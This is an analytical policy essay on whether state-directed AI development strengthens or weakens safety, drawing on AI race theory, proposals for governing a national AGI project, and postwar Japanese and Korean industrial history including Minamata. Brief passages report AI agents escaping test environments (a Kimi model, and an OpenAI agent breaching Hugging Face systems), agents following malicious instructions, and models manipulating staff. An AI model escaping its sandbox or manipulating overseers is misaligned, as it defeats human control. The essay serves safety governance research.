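Drexel and Kelley concede that China's pursuit of AI had not yet produced a crisis, that disasters can happen anywhere, and that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads the field. They also answer the objection that China regulates AI more than the United States does by arguing that many of China's rules exist to keep companies obedient and suppress information. Remler (2026) takes the same view of these rules in *Red Lines*, a later CNAS report.

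### What has happened since 2023

Chinese discussion of AI's dangers has become more open than Drexel and Kelley expected. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that relatively few people in China were speaking out about these dangers and that whistleblowers there had essentially no protection. By August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "significant shift" in how China's AI community viewed and discussed safety. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder has co-written a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". In September 2026, the Chinese government published a new safety framework, which warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development and calls for vigilance about a possible loss of human control.

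A general warning is much easier to publish than an embarrassing failure, though. Thorbecke gives one example of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, getting round the restrictions of a test environment, and an American security firm reported it. The evidence against Drexel and Kelley would be stronger if a Chinese ministry promptly announced a serious fault in a model it had promoted.

In the best-known AI accident of 2026, an agent from the American company OpenAI broke out of its test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This doesn't refute Drexel and Kelley either, because American developers were ahead and so met new risks sooner. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies are debating.

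Remler cites one direct comparison, in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The difference is large and the fault is serious, but the comparison provides little evidence about concealment, and a smaller safety budget or a lack of time could explain the difference as easily as political control.

The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a more confident view from Beijing, that if an AI system went out of control, the authorities could shut it down, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. Few democratic governments could act so fast. Yet that power helps only if someone tells the authorities in time, and Drexel and Kelley expect China's system to fail at that step.

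### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise any country's race to superintelligence. They argue that the assumptions people use to justify a US race also make the race extremely dangerous.

One premise is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. It would have to become powerful suddenly, before rivals could catch up or intervene, and it would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents. The other premise is that governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do. Without that understanding, they would have no reason to race.

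Katzke and Futerman argue from these premises that racing could lead to war. If an American project was about to leave China defenceless, China would have good reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons. It might hold back if it didn't understand the threat or notice the project, but the argument for racing assumes that it understands, and huge data centres are hard to hide. It might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's hope of using a comfortable lead to make AI safe, because a lead long enough for that may also provoke an attack.

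The premises also imply a greater danger of losing control. A sudden jump in ability would leave little time to develop new controls, and controls that worked on a weaker system might fail on a far stronger one. Racing would also draw researchers away from this work. If the few people in charge of a system able to defeat foreign armies did keep control of it, they could use it against their own country's institutions.

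Both premises are open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and others' view that spies would soon erase any lead. If they are right, war is less likely and there is much less reason to race. Loss of control would remain a danger, because an AI system could do enormous harm without being able to defeat every army. Governments might also race or attack each other anyway if they wrongly expect a decisive advantage.

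Rendall and colleagues think policymakers in well-informed governments are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. The researchers find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless, although clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change that. War therefore seems less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest, but leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously won't take precautions against it either. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, at least judging by its public statements and behaviour.

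The case for racing depends on both premises, so doubts about them don't help it. They do limit the scope of the argument against it. Most governments promote AI for ordinary reasons such as growth and general military strength, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument counts against a crash programme, but not against South Korea's loans to AI companies.

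### Could rivals trust each other to stop?

A supporter of racing might accept these dangers but say the race is unavoidable because it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead presents a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too.

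In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is more than 1/9, so even a suspicious government should hold back.

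This result depends heavily on the low value given to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is about how bad victory would be. A president who expects to keep control of the AI, and of the people running it, will value victory far more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

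They give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse that choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

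Any such agreement would need inspection, and *The Manhattan Trap* seems too hopeful about this. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic in that paper because a superintelligence project would require very large data centres and would look different from civilian AI. But companies already train general-purpose models for commercial customers in very large data centres, so it may already be difficult to tell such a project from ordinary work. Katzke and Futerman admit that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that improved methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

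### A verdict about power more than neglect

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad", but they hold this view loosely. They are more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good.

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with similar technology, and it would work more closely with the president. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. This would make it easier for a small group to seize power, perhaps permanently. A good founding law could provide checks and balances, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them. Competition between companies restrains each of them even if no official enforces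 a rule.

They argue that centralising wouldn't greatly reduce the risk of AI taking over, because China would probably speed up in response and regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies. They don't claim that a single project would neglect alignment. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many in the field do, and acknowledge that the dangers of an AI takeover or the spread of weapons might outweigh those of concentrated power. A reader who worries mostly about alignment could therefore accept nearly all of their analysis and still favour a single project.

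### Companies, democracies and missing rates

Private companies also rush and keep secrets. A CNAS commentary (2023) warned that competition had already led technology companies to release unsafe AI systems, citing Microsoft's and Google's hasty chatbot launches as an example. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly concerned that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, so companies are partly responsible for the rivalry that supposedly corrupts a state programme.

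Companies can have bad incentives without state direction, but a government can inspect a company it doesn't own, and rivals can embarrass that company. A government that runs its own project has no higher authority to inspect it, so critics worry more about merging companies than about regulating them.

Democracies have also had comparable disasters. NASA, a US government agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after engineers at its contractor had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets. The Fukushima nuclear accident happened in democratic Japan in 2011. These cases weaken the claim that authoritarian government is the main cause of such failures. They do less to weaken the claim about state direction, since the shuttle was a prestigious government programme whose managers were under pressure to launch. Any advantage democracies have may lie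 in how they respond after a disaster. A public commission explained the Challenger accident within five months, though NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003 and investigators found some of the same organisational faults.

Drexel and Kelley also list disasters without giving a rate. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would have about four times as many disasters even if both countries were equally careful. Their cases span some sixty years and were chosen because things went badly, which leaves out any warnings that Chinese officials passed on and acted upon. A fair comparison would count accidents per train journey or per hour of use, and would measure how long each government took to admit them. This is difficult because a government that hides accidents will appear to have fewer of them. That is a reason to distrust official Chinese figures, but it doesn't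 show what the true figures are.

Even a reliable accident rate for Chinese AI wouldn't show whether state direction caused the accidents. Thorbecke reports that Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China. With that many models competing, a high accident rate could come from commercial haste, which a single national project would be meant to end.

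## The view that the result depends on how the state is organised

A third position holds that the outcome depends on how a state recruits, rewards, informs and restrains its officials, whereas supporters and critics of state direction often treat "the government" as a single actor that will either take care or fail to. On this view, state direction produces more of whatever the state rewards. Whether a ministry gets punctual model launches or finds more faults depends on which of these it promotes people for, and the effect is larger when the ministry is more capable. Forethought tentatively opposes centralising Western AI development, but it comes close to this position when it recommends improving either arrangement instead of trying to make a single project more likely.

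### Embedded autonomy

The best-known theory of this kind comes from *Embedded Autonomy* (Evans 1995), which compared how Brazil, India and South Korea tried to build computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Evans asked what kind of state intervention works. He thought the old debate about how much a state should intervene was sterile, because every modern state intervenes.

Evans contrasted two extreme types of state. In a predatory state such as Zaire, only personal ties hold the administration together, and officials use their posts for their own gain. A developmental state hires on merit and offers long careers, so its officials come to share goals and gain some independence from outside interests. They also keep in close contact with firms. Evans argued that officials need both the independence and the contacts. Without contacts, they wouldn't know what firms could do and couldn't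 rely on them to carry out a policy. Well-connected officials would end up serving particular firms if they had no strong organisation behind them. He placed South Korea near the developmental extreme, with Brazil and India somewhere in between.

He also distinguished four roles that a state can play in an industry. It is a "custodian" when it mainly polices firms, and a "demiurge" when it produces goods itself because it doubts private firms can. It is a "midwife" when it draws new firms into the industry, for example with tariffs and subsidies, and it practises "husbandry" when it helps existing firms keep up with foreign rivals. South Korea relied mostly on midwifery and husbandry and built the strongest industry of the three. Brazil and India put more effort into restrictive rules and state-owned producers, which left their officials less able to help firms later.

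Two approaches to AI safety would give the state roles that Evans found less effective. A single national project would make it a producer, or "demiurge", and strict regulation would make it a "custodian". But Evans was measuring industrial growth, and slowing firms down may be part of a safety regulator's job.

Evans also found that states lost influence over firms as the firms succeeded. By the late 1980s, some of the companies that governments had supported were strong enough to form alliances with multinationals such as IBM, and they needed state protection less. An AI company might likewise accept inspectors while it depends on public loans and computing power, then resist them when it no longer needs that support. A government that wants inspection rights would probably do better to include them in the terms of the first loan.

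### The lead agencies behind chips and cars

In *Building on a swamp*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Cherif, Hasanov and Xie (2026) credit East Asia's success partly to a "leading agency" that chose industries, coordinated ministries and built up expert knowledge. Their "4A" model describes how such an agency works. *Ambition-Agency* means ambitious goals and the power to pursue them. *Autonomy* is the freedom to design policies and experiment without undue meddling. *Accountability* runs upwards to the executive, sideways to other agencies and firms, and through the agency itself. *Adaptability* means adjusting to new economic, technological and social conditions.

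In Taiwan, the Council for Economic Planning and Development set priorities and the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) did the technical work. ITRI employed more than 4,000 electronics specialists in the 1980s. ITRI and its electronics laboratory created 18 companies in that decade, and the chipmakers UMC and TSMC both came out of the laboratory. ITRI got its money through the executive without having to ask the legislature. The council judged its success mainly by results that were hard to fake, such as exports.

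South Korea's Economic Planning Board had a harder time with cars. In the 1970s it wanted Korean carmakers to compete abroad, but President Park preferred subsidies and tariffs and largely bypassed the board. By 1980 Park was dead, an oil crisis had brought all three carmakers close to bankruptcy, and the board had blamed the old policy in an internal report for high prices and low quality. The new president backed the board, which set export targets and rewarded or punished firms according to their results. Production rose from about 133,000 cars in 1981 to 1.08 million in 1988, and the share exported rose from 20 to 53 per cent.

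Cherif and colleagues present this as a story about ambition, but it is also about how a state corrects its errors. Officials who had argued for a different policy could carry it out only after a new president and a crisis arrived. A body of AI safety experts could be right for just as long without changing policy.

### From growth to safety

Both theories explain growth, and applying them to safety requires separate evidence. Cherif and colleagues judge their agencies by output, exports and patents. They mention safety only in describing the 1970s, when the South Korean government trusted domestic manufacturers so little that it banned them from making safety-related car parts. The ban was sensible because South Korea could import the parts, but the leading country in AI does not have that option.

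Some of the features that helped growth could harm safety. Freedom from the legislature protected ITRI's budget from political favouritism, but legislators are among the people a worried citizen might complain to. The Economic Planning Board's strict hierarchy kept lobbyists out, but such a hierarchy might also keep out an engineer with bad news. Evans acknowledges that embedded autonomy, as he first describes it, connects officials to industrial firms and excludes other groups. People harmed by a product may therefore have no contact with the officials promoting it. Evans suggests that also having ties to workers could give a state a sturdier basis for change, and cites Austria and the Indian state of Kerala, but he is discussing economic and social transformation rather than safety.

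The evidence on growth is also incomplete. Cherif and colleagues chose two industries that succeeded, so their cases can't show how often agencies with the same features failed. Evans's comparison is stronger on this point because it includes Brazil and India, which did less well.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and institutional learning, offers a theory more closely related to safety. Tran proposes five conditions for institutions to correct a mistake: they must recognise and retain relevant knowledge, pass it to one another, protect people who challenge a decision, give someone authority to change it, and keep a workable alternative.

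Correcting a fault in an AI system requires both the authority to act and an alternative to the system. A hospital whose committee can suspend an AI system is unlikely to correct a fault if it can't treat patients safely without that system. A hospital that could easily switch systems is also unlikely to correct one if nobody there has a duty to consider complaints. Tran compares the United States, China and France, but the sources document mandates and resources much better than they document complaints that led to a correction. The five conditions are therefore a reasonable proposal that the evidence does not yet establish.

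A capable administration may also be good at keeping failures out of public view. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) examined ten industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index of online public services and a database of AI incidents drawn from public reports. A rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident in that country the next year. But the index had no clear relation to the number of incidents per head. Niu suggests that efficient administrations deal with failures internally, so fewer become public even though the system is no safer.

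The sample is small, the main result is only weakly significant, and better administration might have prevented some incidents. Niu presents the incidents-per-head result as a measure of how common incidents are once some have become visible, but it appears to include years with no recorded incidents. The study is a good reason not to treat a short list of incidents as proof of safety, but it doesn't establish that capable states hide failures.

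### Seven safety features for a national project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with specialists to ask how to make a centralised US project less dangerous if it happens. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. She proposes seven features: information escalation, pause protocols, board oversight, audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, research on verifying international agreements, and a plan for automated research.

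She proposes **reporting triggers** so that leaders do not hear of a problem too late. Technical teams would report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever they increased effective computing power by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Neither a schedule nor a list would be enough alone, because a model's ability could jump suddenly between scheduled reports and the list could omit a danger that nobody had foreseen. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping, giving leaders time to prepare.

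For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her version would send a warning to the president and the relevant teams at the same time, so middle managers could not soften it first.

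Dissent channels would protect employees who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of punishment. Some government agencies only let employees register an objection, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants a procedure that has to resolve it, like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a panel of three reviews the case, ideally technical experts from outside the employee's chain of command. An employee could stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them, and could appeal against the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests changing the law that protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", because AI risks are often too uncertain to meet that test. The law could instead protect contractors who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

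**Pause rules** are meant to keep a project from carrying on while people argue. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The person who carries out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff who requested the halt might have to justify it within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, so a saboteur could misuse this power only briefly.

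The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before a training run, before using a new model internally and before giving it access to more systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. If tests were inconclusive, the project could not proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses.

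**A board with binding power** would prevent leaders from simply overruling a warning. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but their advice wasn't binding. Today the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can make recommendations to the Department of Energy, which must respond but can reject them. Congress would give the AI board power to forbid a training run or a use of a model within the project. Civilian technical experts would sit on it, and the project would need a supermajority of the board to move past a checkpoint. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, although Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of a rival could still affect how much risk its members accept.

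**Separate risk monitoring** is meant to keep people from understating risks because they want to proceed. One team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and other people would decide how to respond. In a 1983 report, the US National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between assessing and managing risks, but warned that separating the staff could hamper communication. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate the two teams because the stakes are so high, and suggests that they meet weekly to stay in touch. But independence won't make the estimates accurate, because forecasters have no established method for predicting AI catastrophes. Auditors would separately check that the project followed its own rules.

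The geopolitics division would track foreign AI programmes and plan for crises. Keeping it separate would make it harder for developers to exaggerate a rival's progress to justify haste. A verification project would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. The plan for automated research would cap how much AI systems could speed up the work, because research that runs 30 times faster may need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

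Many of these features come from nuclear power, aviation and manufacturing, where engineers have a much clearer idea of what a fault looks like. In AI, they are likely to work best when someone has already recognised a danger, and less well when a model conceals it.

### Can a government bind itself?

A government that makes rules for its own project can also drop them, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival seems close. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the government about plans to train very large models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies also leave themselves room to relax their own rules. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead.

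A statute is harder to drop than an order because Congress would have to vote to repeal it. But a president who disliked the board could weaken it by appointing compliant members or leaving seats empty. The law governing the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board limits the first tactic by requiring members to have proven expertise and Senate confirmation, and by allowing no more than three of the five to belong to one party. Such rules help less when Congress is in as much of a hurry as the president.

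Foreign partners could hold a veto that no domestic majority can remove. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* predicts that participating countries would demand checks and balances because each would fear losing power to the others. That fear is more dependable than goodwill, provided the partners control something the project needs. Taiwan is a partial precedent. From 1979, a group of advisers, nearly all of them foreign, had an effective veto over its technology policy, though the government could presumably have dismissed them.

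Surviving competitors are another safeguard, because they look for faults in one another's systems and give the government alternative suppliers. If its army and ministries all depend on one model, the government is in the position of Tran's first hospital, with the authority to suspend the system but no safe way to manage without it. This is a good argument for state direction that leaves several developers in place. Merging them might not end the rivalry, since Forethought points out that teams inside a single project could race each other.

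### Where the three views part

The institutional view also has a weakness, because its supporters can explain any result after the fact by calling a programme's institutions good if it succeeded and bad if it failed. A fair test requires describing the institutions before looking at the outcome. Five factual questions make that possible, and the three views predict different answers to them.

| Question | State direction strengthens safety | State direction weakens safety | It depends on the institutions |
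|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices the fault? | Government testers find faults that customers and companies miss | Outsiders find them, often after officials have missed or hidden them | Government testers find them if they have full access and their careers don't depend on the launch |
| Is the regulator independent of the promoter? | It matters little, and a single authority acts faster | Independence on paper gives way when the programme matters to national strength | Real independence produces earlier and firmer decisions |
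| Does bad news reach the top? | Yes, because the chain of command is short and clear | It arrives late and softened, above all in prestigious programmes | Yes, where staff can bypass their managers safely |
| Who outside the state can force a correction? | Outsiders rarely need to, because the state corrects itself | Almost nobody can, so change follows a disaster | Courts, legislators, allies, buyers or competitors can, and correction is faster where they are strong |
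| Do AI programmes fund safety work? | Safety budgets grow with the programme | Money goes to chips and data centres, and safety is cut first | Funding follows what officials have to answer for |

Independence is probably the easiest of these to test, because some countries have moved a regulator out of the ministry that promoted the industry it regulates. If independence matters, the regulator's decisions should change after the move, even though the country and the technology stay the same. Export discipline offers a test of outside pressure, because foreign buyers press for some corrections and not others.

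*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' safety research partly by whether they have a national research body or programme, dedicated government funding and a public report on AI risks since 2024. These are useful minimum standards, but a country can meet all of them with a small grant and a single report. The three views differ most over what happens to the safety budget when a programme falls behind a foreign rival. Supporters of state direction would expect the budget to survive, while critics would expect officials to divert it to other uses. Those who hold the institutional view expect it to survive where it is controlled by someone other than the ministry promoting AI.

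## Product quality and mercury poisoning in postwar Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea provide a good test of export discipline because foreign buyers pressed firms there to correct some faults but took no interest in others. Within about twenty-five years, Japanese exporters replaced a reputation for shoddy goods with one for reliability. Hyundai later recovered from a similar reputation in the American car market in about six years. Yet a Japanese chemical company kept discharging mercury into the sea for twelve years after a doctor reported that people nearby were falling ill, and the trade ministry helped it continue.

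### Standards and inspection in Japan

For years after 1945, American shoppers associated "Made in Japan" with cheap goods that soon broke. This was a national problem because Japan had to pay for imported fuel and raw materials with exports. No exporter could solve it alone, since a shopper whose Japanese cigarette lighter failed seldom knew which company had made it and blamed Japan instead. A careless manufacturer saved money on quality, but careful manufacturers also suffered from the damage to the country's reputation. That gave the government a good reason to set minimum standards.

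The Industrial Standardization Law of 1949 created the Japanese Industrial Standards (JIS), which set dimensions, materials and test methods for industrial products. Firms did not have to follow them, but a factory that wanted to put the JIS mark on its goods had to let officials examine its equipment and quality control as well as the goods. The stricter Export Inspection Law of 1957 barred listed goods from leaving Japan until government inspectors or an approved private body had passed them. Cameras that passed carried a small gold sticker.

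Inspectors could not test everything, so they generally took a sample from each batch. Suppose an inspector tests 20 items and accepts the batch only if all of them work. A batch with 10 per cent defective items will pass about 12 per cent of the time, and one with 1 per cent will pass about 82 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore stops most of the worst batches, but it lets some through and rejects some fairly good ones. Inspection also happens after the factory has spent money making the defective items, and it reveals little about what went wrong.

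### Control charts and the Deming Prize

Statistical process control is a method for detecting problems during production. It relies mainly on the control chart, which the American physicist Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s while working for the Bell telephone system. Every process varies a little, and the chart helps workers distinguish that ordinary variation from a change with a particular cause, such as a worn tool.

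Suppose a factory makes steel shafts 10 mm thick. When the machine is working normally, the thickness of individual shafts has a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. Every hour a worker measures four shafts and plots their average on a chart. An average of four varies less than a single shaft, with a standard deviation of 0.02/√4, or 0.01 mm. The chart has limits three of these standard deviations on either side of the target, at 9.97 and 10.03 mm.

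One afternoon the four shafts measure 10.02, 10.05, 10.04 and 10.05 mm. Their average is 10.04 mm, which is above the upper limit. A machine in good order would produce an average outside the limits only about once in 370 samples, so the worker stops it and finds that the cutting tool has worn down. If the customer accepts anything between 9.90 and 10.10 mm, a final inspector would have passed all four shafts. By using the chart, the worker has found the fault before the factory has made any bad shafts. This only works for quantities that somebody has decided to measure.

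In the late 1940s, engineers with the American occupation forces began teaching quality control to Japanese equipment makers because the forces needed working telephones and radios. The Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers (JUSE), a private body founded in 1946, started its own courses in 1949. It invited the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught an eight-day course in Tokyo in the summer of 1950 and also spoke to senior executives. Deming told them that better quality would lower their costs by reducing wasted material and repairs. He gave up the royalties from his printed lectures, and JUSE used the money to set up the Deming Prize, which it first awarded to companies in 1951.

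The government set a minimum standard for exports and could stop goods that fell below it, while private engineers at JUSE and in the companies worked out how to exceed it. JUSE was already running courses eight years before the 1957 law. Deming's contribution is easy to exaggerate. Joseph Juran, another American who taught quality management in Japan, later said that the Japanese would have become leaders in quality even if he and Deming had stayed at home.

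Even some of the government's contribution came from industry. Nagai's *From Coal to Petroleum* (2025) contrasts Johnson's account, in which the trade ministry (MITI) leads, with research by Japanese historians who used company and trade association records. One of them found that when MITI set out to develop the mould-making industry in 1956, the industry's association told officials what its members needed, which made the policy more effective. Such cooperation did little harm to product quality because the ministry, the companies and the foreign customers all wanted goods that worked.

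### Hyundai in the United States

South Korea's car industry shows that export discipline can take a long time to work. In the 1980s, the government pushed carmakers to export but also protected them from competition at home. As Cherif and colleagues describe, the Economic Planning Board forced Kia out of passenger cars in 1981 and blocked Samsung's plan to enter the market in 1989. South Korean drivers therefore had few alternatives if they disliked a car, while Americans could turn to many other makers.

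In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States, and its carmakers responded by moving to more expensive models, which gave Hyundai a good opportunity there. Hyundai introduced its small Excel in America in 1986 for $4,995 and sold about 169,000 cars in the first year. In 1987 its American sales rose by 56 per cent while the whole market shrank by 10 per cent. Cherif and colleagues present this as a success and say consumers had begun to favour South Korean cars for their price and quality.

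Many owners changed their minds when the cars began to break down. By 1998 Hyundai's annual sales in the United States had fallen to about 90,000. The export figures had counted cars sold, and buyers needed several years to find out how long the cars would last. An official looking at the 1987 figures would have seen no reason to punish the company.

Hyundai's recovery began in late 1998, when it offered American buyers a warranty of ten years or 100,000 miles on the engine and transmission. Few customers would have believed an advertisement promising better cars, but the warranty meant that Hyundai would have to pay for repairs if the cars failed. Chung Mong-koo, who took charge at about the same time, gave the quality department more power and made managers fix faults before launching new models. J.D. Power, which surveys buyers of new cars, counted 272 problems per 100 South Korean cars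 in 1998 and 117 in 2004, when they did slightly better than the American brands. Hyundai was selling about 400,000 cars a year in the United States by 2003.

The state had made Hyundai dependent on foreign customers, but the customers themselves punished the company for poor quality, and its managers decided how to respond. The quality drive did not prevent concealment. In 2016 a Hyundai engineer, Kim Gwang-ho, told the American road-safety regulator that the company was handling dangerous engine faults improperly. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million over late recalls, and the regulator later paid Kim more than $24 million. Drivers whose engines failed could not tell what the company had known beforehand.

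### Minamata, 1956 to 1968

Minamata is a small city on the coast of south-western Japan. Its largest employer, the chemical company Chisso, used mercury as a catalyst to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of plastics and synthetic fibres. Some of the mercury turned into methylmercury, which damages the nervous system, and flowed into the bay with the waste water. It accumulated in fish and then in the people who ate them.

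The European Environment Agency's chapter *Minamata disease* gives the fullest account of what followed. Its co-author Masazumi Harada had studied the victims since 1961, and the chapter is very critical of the government. But the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's own history, *Lessons from Minamata Disease and Mercury Management in Japan*, agrees with it on most of the main events.

Signs of trouble appeared before anyone diagnosed a patient. The local fishing cooperative's annual catch fell from an average of 459 tonnes in 1950–53 to 96 tonnes in 1956. Cats that ate the fish staggered, had convulsions and died. A prefectural official who inspected the factory after complaints in 1952 recommended analysing the waste water, but the prefecture did not do so.

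In April 1956, a five-year-old girl arrived at Chisso's hospital unable to walk or speak properly, and her younger sister soon developed the same symptoms. The hospital notified the public health centre on 1 May, the date of the disease's official discovery. By the end of August, the hospital's director, Hajime Hosokawa, had reported 30 cases and 11 deaths. In November, after about ten weeks of work, researchers at Kumamoto University concluded that the disease was not infectious and came from eating contaminated fish, and they suspected the factory's waste was the source.

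Kumamoto prefecture considered using the food safety law to ban the sale of fish from the bay. Shizuoka prefecture had used the law in 1950 against poisonous shellfish, also without knowing which substance was responsible. Kumamoto first asked the health ministry, which replied in September 1957 that a ban was impossible because there was no clear evidence that all the fish in the area were poisonous. A lawyer later asked the official responsible why he had been so cautious when he had gone beyond the law to import polio vaccine. He answered that "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak".

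In September 1958, Chisso moved the outlet for its acetaldehyde waste from the bay to the mouth of a river. Hosokawa objected that new patients near the river would prove the waste was the cause. New patients appeared there within months. In July 1959, the university team announced that the poison was mercury, most likely in an organic compound.

Hosokawa had meanwhile been adding the factory's waste water to cats' food. On 7 October 1959, after 78 days, one of them, cat 400, developed the disease. Chisso kept the result secret and stopped his experiments for a time. On 12 November, a committee advising the health ministry confirmed that organic mercury was the cause but did not name the factory. The ministry dissolved the committee the next day.

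In December, Chisso installed a waste-treatment plant that could not remove methylmercury, though most residents thought it would solve the problem. The company deceived the university's researchers with a fake sample. It also paid patients and bereaved families "sympathy money" if they agreed to make no further claims, even if the factory later proved to be the cause.

Public interest then declined. A committee of Tokyo professors, funded mainly by Chisso, encouraged rival theories, including the theory that rotten fish caused the poisoning. The prefecture measured mercury in the hair of 1,645 fishermen in 1960 and found high levels on both sides of the sea, but it never told them the results. In 1962, Katsuro Irukayama of Kumamoto University extracted a methylmercury compound from the factory's sludge, which showed that acetaldehyde production was the source. After a newspaper reported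 his finding, his dean reprimanded him and telephoned Chisso to apologise.

Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde by this process in May 1968. On 26 September, the government officially recognised that the company's methylmercury had caused the disease.

### The trade ministry and acetaldehyde

Chisso was important to MITI's plans because acetaldehyde was an ingredient in many other products. Nagai describes its use in acetic acid, in the synthetic fibre vinylon, which competed with cotton, and in octanol, which makes vinyl plastic flexible. Japan had imported its octanol until Chisso began making it from acetaldehyde in 1952. By 1959, the Minamata factory accounted for 85 per cent of the country's output. Japan was running a trade deficit, and plastic products were among its main exports.

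In the late 1950s, MITI officials pressed the government's water quality section every week not to ban waste water discharge. The European Environment Agency reports that they said Japan would never achieve economic growth if a company as large as Chisso had to stop. In 1958, MITI also asked the health ministry not to make a definite statement about the source of the poisoning while the poison was still unidentified, according to the case report *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture*.

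At a meeting of ministries on 11 November 1959, MITI's representative gave two fair scientific reasons for doubt. Nobody had fallen ill near other factories that used the same process, and nobody had explained how the inorganic mercury used in the factory could become the organic mercury suspected of causing the poisoning. Later research found that Chisso produced more acetaldehyde than any other company and more methylmercury per tonne of acetaldehyde, partly because of changes it had made to increase output. Salt in the factory's water supply also converted the methylmercury into a form that escaped more easily.

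But protecting people did not require the answers, since knowing that the fish were poisonous was enough to ban their sale. Chisso also had evidence that would have settled much of the argument. One of its researchers had shown in 1951 that the process created organic mercury, and cat 400 had fallen ill a month before the meeting.

In October 1959 MITI told Chisso to close the river outlet and install the treatment plant, and the company did both. The ministry could therefore change how the factory operated without a formal legal order, but it failed to make sure that the new equipment removed mercury.

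The Japanese government also had legal powers it did not use. Two water-quality laws passed in 1958 applied only to waters and factories that the government had designated, and acetaldehyde plants were exempt. In 2004, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government could and should have designated the area by the end of November 1959. By then the government knew about the deaths, could have recognised Chisso's mercury as the highly probable cause, and could have measured it in the waste. The court held that by December the minister in charge of MITI should have ordered Chisso to treat its waste properly or stop using the facility.

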